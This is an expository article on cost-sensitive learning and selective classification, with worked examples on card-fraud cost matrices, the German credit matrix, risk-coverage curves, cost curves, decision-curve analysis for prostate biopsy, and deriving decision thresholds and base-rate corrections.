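# Cost-sensitive learning and selective classification: deciding when a model should act, abstain or compute further

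## The decision and the quantities it depends on

Cost-sensitive learning is machine learning for problems where some mistakes are worse than others. Selective classification, which older papers call classification with a reject option, allows a model to make no prediction on some cases. Both are about what to do with the output of a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of several classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), starts from the observation that machine learning models normally make a prediction every time, even when it is likely to be wrong.

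The most probable answer is not always the best one to act on. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a large card payment that a bank may rationally refuse even though it is most likely legitimate. In the paper's illustrative figures, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs 20 dollars, because it annoys a customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it.

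Suppose a payment of 2,000 dollars has a 5% chance of being fraudulent. Approving it loses, on average, 0.05 × 2,000 − 0.95 × 40 = 62 dollars, while refusing it loses 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 18 dollars. The bank should therefore refuse the payment, even though 19 out of 20 such payments are legitimate. For a payment of 100 dollars with the same chance of fraud, approval loses only about 3 dollars and refusal still loses 18, so the bank should approve it.

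The bank acts on a prediction when it approves or refuses a payment. It could also abstain and hand the payment to a fraud analyst (researchers call this deferral), or find out more before deciding, for instance by texting the customer or running a slower model. If a 3-dollar check always showed whether a payment was fraudulent, the bank would refuse the frauds, approve everything else, and come out about 36 dollars ahead per payment instead of 18 behind. No real check is that good, but a much worse one could still be worth running.

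There is no sharp line between abstaining and gathering more information. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) lists a human expert, a more powerful model and additional data collection as options for handling a case after the model abstains. But abstention usually carries a fixed penalty and ends the model's involvement, whereas further computation changes the probabilities the system then uses to decide.

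### Probabilities, costs and base rates

The 5% in the example is the probability that this payment is fraudulent, given what the bank knows about it. Statisticians call this class probability the posterior. The $62 and $18 are expected costs. Each is the average cost of one decision across the possible true classes, weighted by the probability of each class for this payment.

By convention, the positive class is the one someone is looking for, here fraud. A false positive is a legitimate payment that the bank refuses, and a false negative is a fraud that it approves.

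The base rate is the share of positive cases in a population. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, the base rate is 0.1%, and a payment with a class probability of 5% is fifty times as likely to be fraudulent as the average payment. A class probability that is right for one population can be badly wrong for another with a different base rate. Suppose a developer trains a model on a sample that is half fraud, and the model gives some payment a 98% chance of being fraudulent, or odds of 49 to 1. In live traffic, legitimate payments outnumber frauds by 999 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of only 49 to 999, or a class probability of about 4.7%. Elkan proved the general form of this correction. It holds as long as only the base rate changes, meaning that frauds look the same in both populations and so do legitimate payments.

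### Calibration and discrimination

Estimated probabilities can rank cases correctly even if their values are wrong, and they can also match observed frequencies but rank cases poorly. Calibration is the agreement between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about one in twenty of the payments that a model marks as 5% likely to be fraudulent should turn out to be fraudulent. Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases, regardless of its exact values. A confidence score is any number used to rank cases by how likely the prediction is to be right, and it discriminates well if right predictions tend to rank above wrong ones.

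A model that gives every payment the base rate of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the attributes of a case as independent within each class, tends to fail in the opposite way. Elkan observed that its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but that it tends to rank cases correctly by class probability.

Calibration matters a great deal for the card payment because the calculation uses the 5% directly. If the true figure had been 1%, approval would have gained the bank about 20 dollars and refusal would have lost it about 20. Calibration can matter less when choosing which predictions to withhold. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out that, for their purposes, an ideal confidence score need only rank predictions coherently, and its absolute values do not matter.

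### Ten cases at two thresholds

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe an abstaining model as a pair of functions (f, g). The first, f, is an ordinary classifier. The second, g, is a selection function, equal to 1 where the model predicts and 0 where it abstains. Coverage is the share of cases on which the model predicts, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases. For a sample of m cases with known true classes, the formulas are

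$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g(x_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)\, g(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} g(x_i)}$$

Here x_i is a case, y_i its true class, and ℓ the loss. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, so selective risk is an error rate. The definitions work equally well with other losses, and *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) applies them to forecasting.

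The usual way to build g is to accept a case when its confidence score reaches a threshold. The table lists ten invented payments in order of confidence.

| Case | Confidence | Prediction | Truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | legitimate | legitimate | right |
| 2 | 0.97 | legitimate | legitimate | right |
| 3 | 0.95 | fraud | fraud | right |
| 4 | 0.91 | legitimate | legitimate | right |
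| 5 | 0.88 | legitimate | fraud | wrong |
| 6 | 0.82 | legitimate | legitimate | right |
| 7 | 0.76 | fraud | fraud | right |
| 8 | 0.69 | legitimate | legitimate | right |
| 9 | 0.61 | fraud | legitimate | wrong |
| 10 | 0.55 | legitimate | fraud | wrong |

With no abstention, coverage is 100% and the error rate is 3 in 10. A threshold of 0.65 accepts cases 1 to 8, of which one is wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 1/8, or 12.5%. A threshold of 0.90 accepts only cases 1 to 4, so coverage falls to 40%. Selective risk falls to zero, but the model abstains on six cases, including three it would have got right.

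Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Selective risk does not always rise with coverage. At a threshold of 0.85, the model accepts five cases, including the confident mistake in case 5, so its selective risk is 20%, compared with 12.5% at a lower threshold where it accepts more cases. A perfect ranking would put all three errors at the bottom of the table, and selective risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage.

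*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. The first is to set a limit on selective risk and seek the largest coverage within it. With a limit of 15%, these ten cases allow 80% coverage. The second is to set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk. If the model must answer nine of the ten payments, the lowest risk it can achieve is two errors in nine, or about 22%.

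The ten confidence scores average 81%, but only 70% of the predictions are right. The scores look overconfident, though ten cases are far too few to establish that. Halving every score would ruin any calibration they have, but it wouldn't change the curve if the threshold were halved too. Lowering the curve without changing the classifier requires a score that ranks the cases better. Geifman and El-Yaniv found a large difference between two scores on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, the error rate was about 10% when they used the network's largest output as the confidence score, and more than 20% when they used a score based on how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

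### Where accuracy fits in

An error rate gives equal weight to the bank's three mistakes, which are approving frauds in cases 5 and 10 and refusing an honest customer in case 9. If each payment is worth 500 dollars, then on Elkan's figures each approved fraud costs 500 dollars and the refusal costs 20, for a total of 1,020 dollars.

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is the correct measure when every error costs the same and the model must always answer. If any error costs 1 and a right prediction costs nothing, the expected cost of predicting a class is one minus the probability of that class, so the most probable class has the lowest expected cost. The average cost over many cases is then the error rate, which is one minus the accuracy. With two classes, this gives a decision threshold of 0.5, and Elkan noted that standard learning algorithms use that threshold implicitly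 because they are designed to maximize accuracy. Unequal costs move the threshold. For the 2,000-dollar payment, refusal becomes the better choice once the probability of fraud passes roughly 3%. Always answering is the special case in which g equals 1 everywhere, and El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that selective risk then becomes ordinary risk.

Using accuracy when these conditions fail can produce a useless model. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a program that approves every payment is 99.9% accurate but stops no fraud. Elkan described a similar failure in C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. When all classes but one are rare, it often prunes its tree to a single node that assigns every case to the common class.

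### What the early work took as given

Some of the earliest work on abstention concerned machines that read print. C. K. Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on the recognition of numerals and symbols in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn printing and equipment noise made some of the signals ambiguous. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated each reading as a statistical decision in which the machine could reject the character instead of identifying it.

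Chow assumed that both the costs and the probabilities are known. The designer assigns a weight in advance to every possible misreading, rejection and correct reading. For example, registering a four as an asterisk may be less serious than registering it as a nine. The designer also knows how often each character occurs and how noise distorts it, which together determine the class probabilities exactly. Chow conceded that realistic noise statistics are usually hard to obtain. He also proposed minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate, which requires no weights.

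Chow's 1970 sequel, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, concentrates on a rule that rejects a character when its largest class probability is too low and sends it for a rescan or manual inspection. Chow warned that rejections seldom reduce errors one for one, because some of the rejected characters would have been read correctly. In the table, the higher threshold rejects cases 6, 7 and 8, whose readings would have been correct.

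Chow's rule is optimal only if the class probabilities are correct. Chow acknowledged that in most recognition tasks the designer does not fully know the underlying distributions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the class probabilities contain errors.

Elkan's 2001 paper still assumed that the costs were known, but the probabilities now had to be estimated by a learning algorithm. It did not include abstention. The most common method at the time was to rebalance the training data, adding or removing examples of one class until the classifier made errors in the desired proportion. Elkan recommended training on the original data and then using the estimated probabilities to compute each decision explicitly. The quality of those estimates is therefore critical, and the naive Bayes example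 suggests they may be poor.

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked which combinations of coverage and selective risk a learner can guarantee from a finite sample of labelled cases, without assuming that the costs or the probability distribution are known. They did make the strong assumption that the labels are free of noise, so that some rule among the candidates classifies every case correctly. Under that assumption, a learner can sometimes guarantee that it makes no errors on the cases it accepts. Fraud detection would rarely satisfy it, since a fraudulent payment and a legitimate one can look identical to the bank. A year later, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) extended the theory beyond the noise-free setting in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, but computational barriers forced them to approximate their strategy with a heuristic.

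Geifman and El-Yaniv argued for leaving costs unspecified because meaningful costs are hard to work out in many applications. Their example was setting a cost for an autopilot disengaging itself. A limit on the error rate is easier to specify, but anyone who picks 2% rather than 5% is still judging how many extra abstentions a prevented error is worth. An ordinary error rate also treats missing a fraud and offending a customer as equal errors.

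The risk-limit approach is still in use. *COVER* (2026) applies it to sleep staging, in which a model assigns each short stretch of a night's recording to a stage of sleep. The method is designed to accept as many of the model's predictions as possible at a single risk target, and it leaves the remaining stretches for further processing.

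## Writing down what each outcome costs

Accuracy puts the same price on every error. A cost matrix replaces that single price with a table that has one row for each decision and one column for each true class. The entry C(i, j) is the cost of making decision i when the true class is j. For a case x, the expected cost of decision i is

$$R(i \mid x) = \sum_j P(j \mid x)\, C(i, j)$$

and the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost. The entries need not be amounts of money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as other possibilities.

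### Matrices that make no sense

With two classes, 0 for negative and 1 for positive, Elkan's two "reasonableness" conditions require a correct prediction to cost less than a wrong one, whichever class is true. A false positive must cost more than a true negative, so C(1, 0) > C(0, 0), and a false negative must cost more than a true positive, so C(0, 1) > C(1, 1). The table uses invented costs for a bank that screens payments to show what happens when a matrix breaks these conditions.

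| What is wrong with the matrix | Approve legitimate | Refuse legitimate | Approve fraud | Refuse fraud | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 100 | 0 | Depends on the chance of fraud |
| Refusing an honest customer is cheaper than approving one | 30 | 20 | 100 | 0 | Refuse everything |
| Refusing a fraud is dearer than approving it | 0 | 20 | 100 | 120 | Approve everything |
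| Both faults at once | 30 | 20 | 100 | 120 | Refuse only if the chance of fraud is below 1/3 |

Elkan leaves the case with both faults as an exercise. In that case, the wrong decision costs less than the right one for both legitimate and fraudulent payments, so the bank refuses payments only when they are probably legitimate. The most likely explanation for such a matrix is that someone swapped two labels.

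If a matrix breaks just one condition, one decision costs at least as much as the other whatever the truth is, so the bank never has a reason to choose it. This is called row dominance. (Elkan calls the more expensive row the dominating one, which is the reverse of usage in game theory.) The reasonableness conditions rule it out for two decisions, but adding a third can bring it back. Suppose the bank with the sensible matrix could also hold a payment for a day, at a cost of 25 if the payment is legitimate and 10 if it is fraudulent. Refusing the payment costs less in both cases, 20 and 0, so holding is never the best choice.

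An option can also be useless without being dominated. Suppose there are two classes, each error costs 10, correct decisions cost nothing, and a third option always costs 6. Neither ordinary decision dominates the third option, because each costs 10 when it is wrong. But at any class probability, the better of the two has an expected cost of at most 5, so the third option is never worth taking.

### Changes that leave decisions alone

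Elkan lists two changes to a matrix that don't affect decisions. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number only changes the units, and adding the same number to every entry only moves the baseline.

More generally, adding a constant k to column j alone raises the expected cost of every decision by the same amount, k × P(j | x), so the order of the decisions stays the same. O'Brien, Gupta and Gray (2008), in *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates*, proved this for any number of classes. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derived it for two classes and noted that it is stronger than the property in Elkan's paper.

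Suppose every fraud brings the bank 15 units of paperwork, whether it approved or refused the payment. Both entries in the fraud column rise by 15, so no decision changes. A fee of 15 on every refusal can change decisions, because it raises only the entries in the refusal row. With the sensible matrix above, the fee raises the chance of fraud at which refusal becomes worthwhile from about 17% to about 29%.

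Ling and Sheng use the column rule to set the cost of every correct decision to zero, which leaves only the extra costs of a false positive and a false negative. Since the units are arbitrary, only the ratio of these two costs affects decisions. So, as Elkan wrote, a two-class matrix has essentially one degree of freedom for decisions.

### The German credit matrix

Elkan's best-known example of a bad cost matrix comes from a dataset that researchers still use, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994). The dataset labels 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks and supplies the matrix. The table compares that matrix with one based on the bank's cash flows.

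| | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Published matrix: refuse | 0 | 1 |
| Published matrix: lend | 5 | 0 |
| Cash matrix: refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Cash matrix: lend | 5 | −1 |

The UCI Machine Learning Repository shows the published matrix with true classes in the rows, whereas Elkan puts decisions in the rows. Anyone who misses the difference will swap the 5 and the 1 and lend to people whose chance of repaying is as low as one in six.

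Elkan objects to the cost of 1 for refusing an applicant who would have repaid. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both entries for refusal should be equal. Some defend the 1 informally as profit the bank has missed, but then the matrix measures missed profit from one baseline and lost principal from another.

Elkan compares two groups of four customers to show how the published matrix misstates the difference between outcomes. The first group has two good customers and two bad ones, and the bank lends to one of each and refuses the others. It earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, which leaves it 4 worse off. The second group has four good customers who all borrow and repay, which leaves the bank 4 better off. The real difference between the groups is therefore 8, but in the published matrix the first group costs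 6 and the second costs 0, a difference of only 6.

This criticism of the accounting is valid, but it may not matter for lending. Let g be the probability that an applicant would repay. Under the published matrix, refusing costs g on average and lending costs 5(1 − g), so the two are equal when g is 5/6. Under the cash matrix, refusing costs nothing and lending costs 5(1 − g) − g on average, so the two are again equal when g is 5/6. The published matrix is the cash matrix with 1 added to the column for applicants who would repay, so by the column rule both matrices give the same decision for every applicant.

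The published figures are a consistent measure of regret, the extra cost of a decision compared with the best one available for that applicant. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, subtract the cost of a correct decision from each column because no classifier can avoid that cost.

Totals are another matter. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for a popular Python library, applies the published matrix to a test set of 250 applicants, 175 of them good. A model with the default cutoff of 0.5 scores −232, and the same model with a tuned cutoff scores −134, which the tutorial describes as nearly a twofold improvement. Converting these scores to cash means adding 1 for each good applicant, or 175 in total. They become −57 and +41. Tuning is worth 98 units on either scale, but the cash figures show that it turned a losing lender into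 a profitable one, and the "twofold" came entirely from the choice of baseline. (A comment in the tutorial's code also gives the theoretical cutoff for labelling someone a bad risk as 1/5. That is the odds, and the probability is 1/6.)

Comparisons between populations are misleading for the same reason. Suppose two towns have 100 applicants each, with 90 good applicants in the first and 50 in the second. A bank that made no mistakes would have a published cost of zero in both towns, but it would earn 90 units in the first and 50 in the second.

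The published matrix can lead to bad decisions if someone adds an option and enters its cash value. Suppose the bank can send any application to another lender for a commission of 0.2. An analyst who adds a row with a cost of −0.2 in both columns will conclude that the bank should send every application to the other lender, because no other entry in the published matrix is below zero. For an applicant who is certain to repay, the bank would give up a profit of 1 to collect 0.2. With the cash matrix, the bank keeps every applicant whose chance of repaying is above about 87%. The published matrix would lead to the same decisions if the new row used the same baseline as the others, with −0.2 for defaulters and 0.8 for repayers.

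### Why Elkan prefers benefits

Elkan recommends writing down benefits instead of costs because benefits have a natural baseline, which is the decision-maker's position just before the decision. An entry is positive if the decision leaves the bank better off than this baseline, and negative otherwise. Missed profits need no entry of their own because they appear as the difference between two rows. Costs measured from the same baseline would work just as well, as the cash matrix shows, but people make fewer mistakes with benefits.

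The matrix behind the card payments discussed earlier follows this recommendation. For a payment of x dollars, the benefits to the bank are

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 20 | −20 |
| Approve | −x | 0.02x |

Here the two entries for refusal should differ, because the effect of refusing a payment depends on whether it was fraudulent. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is, so the refusal row must be constant in Elkan's lending example, but not in every cost matrix.

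The approval entries depend on x, so each payment has a different matrix, and the threshold for refusing changes with the amount. A system could approximate this by splitting fraud into classes such as "small" and "large". Turney (2000) considers such subdivision in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* and calls it an imperfect solution where costs vary continuously.

### Where the figures come from

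Research on cost-sensitive learning usually takes the matrix as given. Ling and Sheng say only that domain experts can supply the figures or that other methods can learn them. In the card-payment matrix, the bank knows x and its own fee, but the two 20s are much less certain. The scikit-learn tutorial, which borrows the design of this matrix, says the refusal values are hard to define and chooses a gain of 50 euros for stopping a fraud and a loss of 5 for refusing an honest customer. With these values, the bank should refuse a payment of 100 once the chance of fraud reaches about 4.5%, compared with about 15.5% on Elkan's figures. It would therefore refuse the 100-dollar payment with a 5% chance of fraud that it approved in the earlier example.

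Sometimes a system has to decide before it knows the cost of a new case. A lender, for example, doesn't know in advance how much of a loan a borrower will repay before defaulting. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, Elkan (2001) announced a paper with Bianca Zadrozny on this situation, in which a system has to learn separate estimators for the probabilities and the costs.

Ling and Sheng mention that, without any cost figures, one can make the cost of misclassifying each class inversely proportional to how common that class is. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a missed fraud then costs 999 times as much as a false alarm, and the bank should refuse every payment with more than the average chance of fraud. This method prevents a classifier from ignoring the rare class. But it isn't based on what fraud or an angry customer costs this bank, and a 999 to 1 ratio would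 be far too high for small payments.

Turney's taxonomy lists nine kinds of cost, including the cost of errors. Tests also have costs, which can depend on circumstances. Blood tests ordered together share the expense of drawing the blood. An exercise stress test may bring on heart failure in someone with heart disease, so its cost depends on the condition the doctor is testing for. Labels are expensive when a physician has to supply them, and Turney represents the choice to ask this "teacher" about a case as an extra row in the matrix. Computation takes time and memory, during training or each time the model makes a prediction. Turney treats delay as part of the cost of an error, since even a correct alarm is of little use if nobody has time to respond. The remaining categories cover training cases, the human work of preparing data and choosing settings, models that change too much from one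 batch of data to the next, and two costs of using learned rules to intervene in a process such as petroleum distillation.

Turney concludes that error costs have a special place in this list because the other costs make sense only in comparison with them. For example, no test is worth running if each one costs more than the worst possible error, but if errors cost far more than tests, it makes sense to run every test that might be relevant. Yet Turney reports that papers on learning with test costs left out error costs until 1995.

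Comparing test costs with error costs requires a common unit. *Anytime Induction of Low-cost, Low-error Classifiers* (2014) assumes that both are on the same scale, and notes that a more general model would need a utility function to combine them. A bank can measure both in dollars, but at a hospital someone has to decide how much laboratory time it is worth spending to avoid a painful complication.

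### When nobody is sure of the costs

Turney suggests representing uncertainty about a cost as a probability distribution. This changes little for a single decision. Expected cost is linear in the entries of the cost matrix, so the decision-maker can replace each uncertain entry with its average for that true class. Choosing a model is harder when costs will change, when users have different costs, or when nobody will specify an average.

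Cost curves deal with this by showing how a classifier performs across the whole range of costs. Let b be the base rate, and let c_FN and c_FP be the extra costs of a false negative and a false positive. The horizontal axis of Drummond and Holte's graph is

$$z = \frac{b\, c_{FN}}{b\, c_{FN} + (1-b)\, c_{FP}}$$

and the vertical axis is expected cost as a fraction of what it would be if the classifier got every case wrong. If FN is the share of positives that the classifier misses and FP is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, this fraction is FN × z + FP × (1 − z). The graph is a straight line from FP on the left to FN on the right. One axis can hold both base rates and costs because, as Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, point out, the best classifier depends only on the ratio of base rate times cost for the two classes.

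Drummond and Holte plot two classifiers for a Japanese credit dataset in which 44.5% of the applications are positive, meaning approved. One is a simple rule called 1R and the other is a C4.5 decision tree. Their lines cross at z = 0.445, so a lender choosing between them only needs to know whether z is above or below that value. When the two errors cost the same, z equals the base rate, so the classifiers have the same accuracy on this dataset. But if lending to a bad applicant costs five times as much as turning away a good one, z falls to about 0.14 and C4.5 is cheaper. If turning away good applicants is the costlier error, 1R is cheaper.

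The same graph can show that neither classifier is worth using. Labelling every case negative has a normalized cost of z, and labelling every case positive has a cost of 1 − z. A classifier is useful only where its line is below both of these. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of an earlier comparison that used sonar data and cost ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. At 5:1 and 10:1, giving every case the same label would have had a lower cost than using any of the classifiers in the reproduction.

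The vertical scale of a cost curve is relative, so it doesn't show how many dollars a bank will lose. Cost curves also require costs to depend only on the class, so they can't be used with the card-payment matrix.

Decision-curve analysis, which is common in medicine, starts from the decision threshold instead of the costs. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, reasoned that the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment reveals how that patient weighs the two errors. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. At exactly 20% he is indifferent, so 0.2 times the harm of a missed cancer equals 0.8 times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. He therefore regards a missed cancer as four times as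 bad. For a threshold t and n patients, the method computes

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.03 is equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a hypothetical group of men, 10% of whom have high-grade prostate cancer. A test detects 40% of these cancers and clears 90% of the other men. For every 100 men, it leads to 4 useful biopsies and 9 unnecessary ones. With these numbers, the formula gives the following net benefits.

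| Threshold | Unnecessary biopsies as bad as one missed cancer | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy after a positive test | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.125 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | −0.500 | −0.020 | 0 |

Using the test is the best policy for thresholds between about 7% and 31%. Two doctors can both use it even if one thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy and the other thinks it is four times as bad. A doctor who thinks it is 19 times as bad should skip the test and biopsy everyone.

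The test itself may be unpleasant or expensive. Vickers and colleagues describe a way to account for this, in which investigators decide how many patients they would put through a perfect test to find one cancer, then subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If the number is 50, they subtract 0.02, which would eliminate the test's advantage at a threshold of 20%.

With real data, the same choice can be best across a wide range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues studied 740 men who had biopsies, 192 of whom had cancer. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy beat both biopsying everyone and biopsying no one at thresholds from about 10% to about 90%. The researchers judged that most men's thresholds would be between 10% and 40%.

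### Harms that resist pricing

Some harms seem impossible to put in a matrix. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, argues that in most applications the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a false positive are unknown and impossible to measure.

The usual reply is that anyone who acts on a probability has already weighed one error against the other. *Decision curve analysis revisited* shows that if P is the gain from treating a sick person and L is the loss from treating a healthy one, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above L/(L + P). Each threshold therefore corresponds to exactly one ratio of L to P. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a clinic that treats everyone with a risk of at least 5% is acting as though untreated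 disease were 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 also sets a ratio, because it treats the two errors as equally bad. Vickers and colleagues note that people can't use a model to make a decision if they can't say whether a 40% risk is high or low.

The reply is sound, but a threshold implies only the ratio of costs, which is enough to choose between two options. It doesn't imply the four separate entries of a cost matrix, so it can't be used to calculate a policy's total cost or to decide whether a new test is worth its price in dollars. Inferring the ratio from the threshold also assumes that the model's probabilities are right. If the true probability is 15% when the model gives 5%, the clinic is acting on a ratio of about 6 to 1 without knowing it.

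A threshold can imply a ratio that nobody has agreed to. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients, so a single threshold for a whole hospital imposes one person's ratio on everyone else. The error limits mentioned earlier as an alternative to prices have the same drawback. The implied ratio is still useful for checking a proposed threshold. A hospital committee that can't price a missed cancer can still say whether 19 unnecessary treatments for each case caught, the ratio implied by a 5% threshold, is more than it would accept.

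## Turning costs into a decision threshold

Just as a threshold implies a cost ratio, a cost matrix implies a threshold. Let p be the probability that a case is positive. A positive decision costs p × C(1, 1) + (1 − p) × C(1, 0) on average, and a negative decision costs p × C(0, 1) + (1 − p) × C(0, 0). The positive decision is at least as cheap when

$$(1-p)\,[C(1,0)-C(0,0)] \;\le\; p\,[C(0,1)-C(1,1)]$$

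The left side is the extra cost of a false positive times the chance that the case is negative. The right side is the extra cost of a false negative times the chance that it is positive. The two sides are equal at the decision threshold, which Elkan gives as

$$p^* = \frac{C(1,0)-C(0,0)}{C(1,0)-C(0,0)+C(0,1)-C(1,1)}$$

If the matrix meets both reasonableness conditions, the two differences are positive and p* lies between 0 and 1. The rule is simpler in odds form, where p*/(1 − p*) equals the extra cost of a false positive divided by the extra cost of a false negative.

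Suppose a false negative costs 9, a false positive costs 1 and correct decisions cost nothing. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. For a case with a 15% chance of being positive, a positive decision costs 0.85 on average and a negative one costs 0.15 × 9 = 1.35. The positive decision has the lower average cost, even though it will be wrong 85 times out of 100. If the chance is 5%, the average costs are 0.95 and 0.45, so the negative decision is better.

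The extra cost of a decision on the wrong side of the threshold grows with the probability's distance from the threshold, and here it is 10 × |p − 0.1|. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 would add a cost of 3 for each case with a 40% chance of being positive, but only 0.1 for a case with an 11% chance. An error in an estimated probability adds no cost unless it moves the case across the threshold. Dmochowski and colleagues credit this observation to Elliott and Lieli, who studied how a lender can maximize its profit.

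### Several classes

With three or more classes, no single threshold will do. The system has to compute the expected cost of every decision and take the lowest. Suppose a bank distinguishes stolen cards from hijacked accounts and can lock an account as well as refuse a payment, with these invented costs:

| | Legitimate | Stolen card | Hijacked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the payment | 0 | 100 | 400 |
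| Refuse the payment | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Lock the account | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Suppose a payment is 80% likely to be legitimate, 12% likely to involve a stolen card and 8% likely to come from a hijacked account. Approving it costs 44 on average, refusing it costs 32 and locking the account costs about 52, so the bank should refuse it. A second payment is also 80% likely to be legitimate, but it is 2% likely to involve a stolen card and 18% likely to come from a hijacked account. Approving this one costs 74 on average, refusing it costs 52 and locking the account costs about 49, so the bank should lock the account. A threshold on the chance of legitimacy would treat both payments the same way.

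### A threshold for each payment

For a card payment of x dollars with a probability f of fraud, Elkan's benefit matrix makes approval worth −xf + 0.02x(1 − f) and refusal worth 20f − 20(1 − f). Collecting the terms in f shows that the bank should approve the payment if

$$f \le \frac{0.02x+20}{1.02x+40}$$

This limit is about 0.40 for a payment of 10 dollars, 0.15 for 100 dollars and 0.04 for 1,000 dollars. For very small payments it approaches one half, because the two 20-dollar entries for refusal are much larger than the entries for approval. For very large payments it approaches 0.02/1.02, or about 2%, the point where the fees on fifty legitimate payments cover the loss on one fraud. The bank should therefore approve a million-dollar payment with a 1.9% chance of fraud. Most banks would probably object to the size of that risk, which a matrix in plain dollars leaves out.

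Using a single threshold for all payments can be expensive. If the bank set the threshold at 15% for every payment, it would approve a 1,000-dollar payment with a 10% chance of fraud and lose 82 dollars on average, compared with 16 dollars if it refused.

### Changing the training data instead

A developer can also leave a standard algorithm alone, with its implicit threshold of 0.5, and change the training data until 0.5 is the right threshold. Elkan's first theorem gives the size of the change. To make a target threshold p* correspond to the threshold p₀ that the algorithm already uses, multiply the number of negative training cases by

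$$k = \frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\cdot\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

With p* = 0.1 and p₀ = 0.5, the factor is 1/9, so a developer with 9,000 negative cases would keep 1,000 of them. The higher the cost of a false negative, the fewer negative cases the algorithm should be trained on.

Elkan's second theorem, the base-rate correction introduced earlier, explains why this works. Suppose that p is correct for a case from a population with base rate b, but the case really comes from a population with base rate b′. If nothing else differs between the populations, the correct probability is

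$$p' = b'\,\frac{p-pb}{b-pb+b'p-bb'}$$

The formula is hard to remember, but the proof is short if it uses odds. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(x\mid 1)}{P(x\mid 0)}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such a case is among positives than among negatives. By assumption it is the same in both populations, so only the second factor changes:

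$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Solving for p′ gives Elkan's formula. For example, a probability of 0.8 at a base rate of 0.5 means odds of 4 to 1. If the base rate changes to 0.05, which is odds of 1 to 19, the new odds are 4 to 19 and the new probability is 4/23, or about 0.17.

The first theorem follows because multiplying the number of negatives by k divides the odds of every case by k. A case at the target threshold has odds of p*/(1 − p*), so the right k turns these odds into p₀/(1 − p₀).

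The second theorem applies to true probabilities, so the correction will not repair a classifier's estimates if they are wrong at the old base rate. When the base rate is still unknown, Elkan suggests training on equal numbers of positives and negatives and correcting the probabilities later.

The developer can change the number of negatives by weighting them, deleting some (undersampling) or duplicating some (oversampling). Elkan advises leaving the rare class unchanged. Any of these methods must keep the same mix of cases within the negative class. For example, deleting only the negatives that look most like positives would break the assumption behind both theorems.

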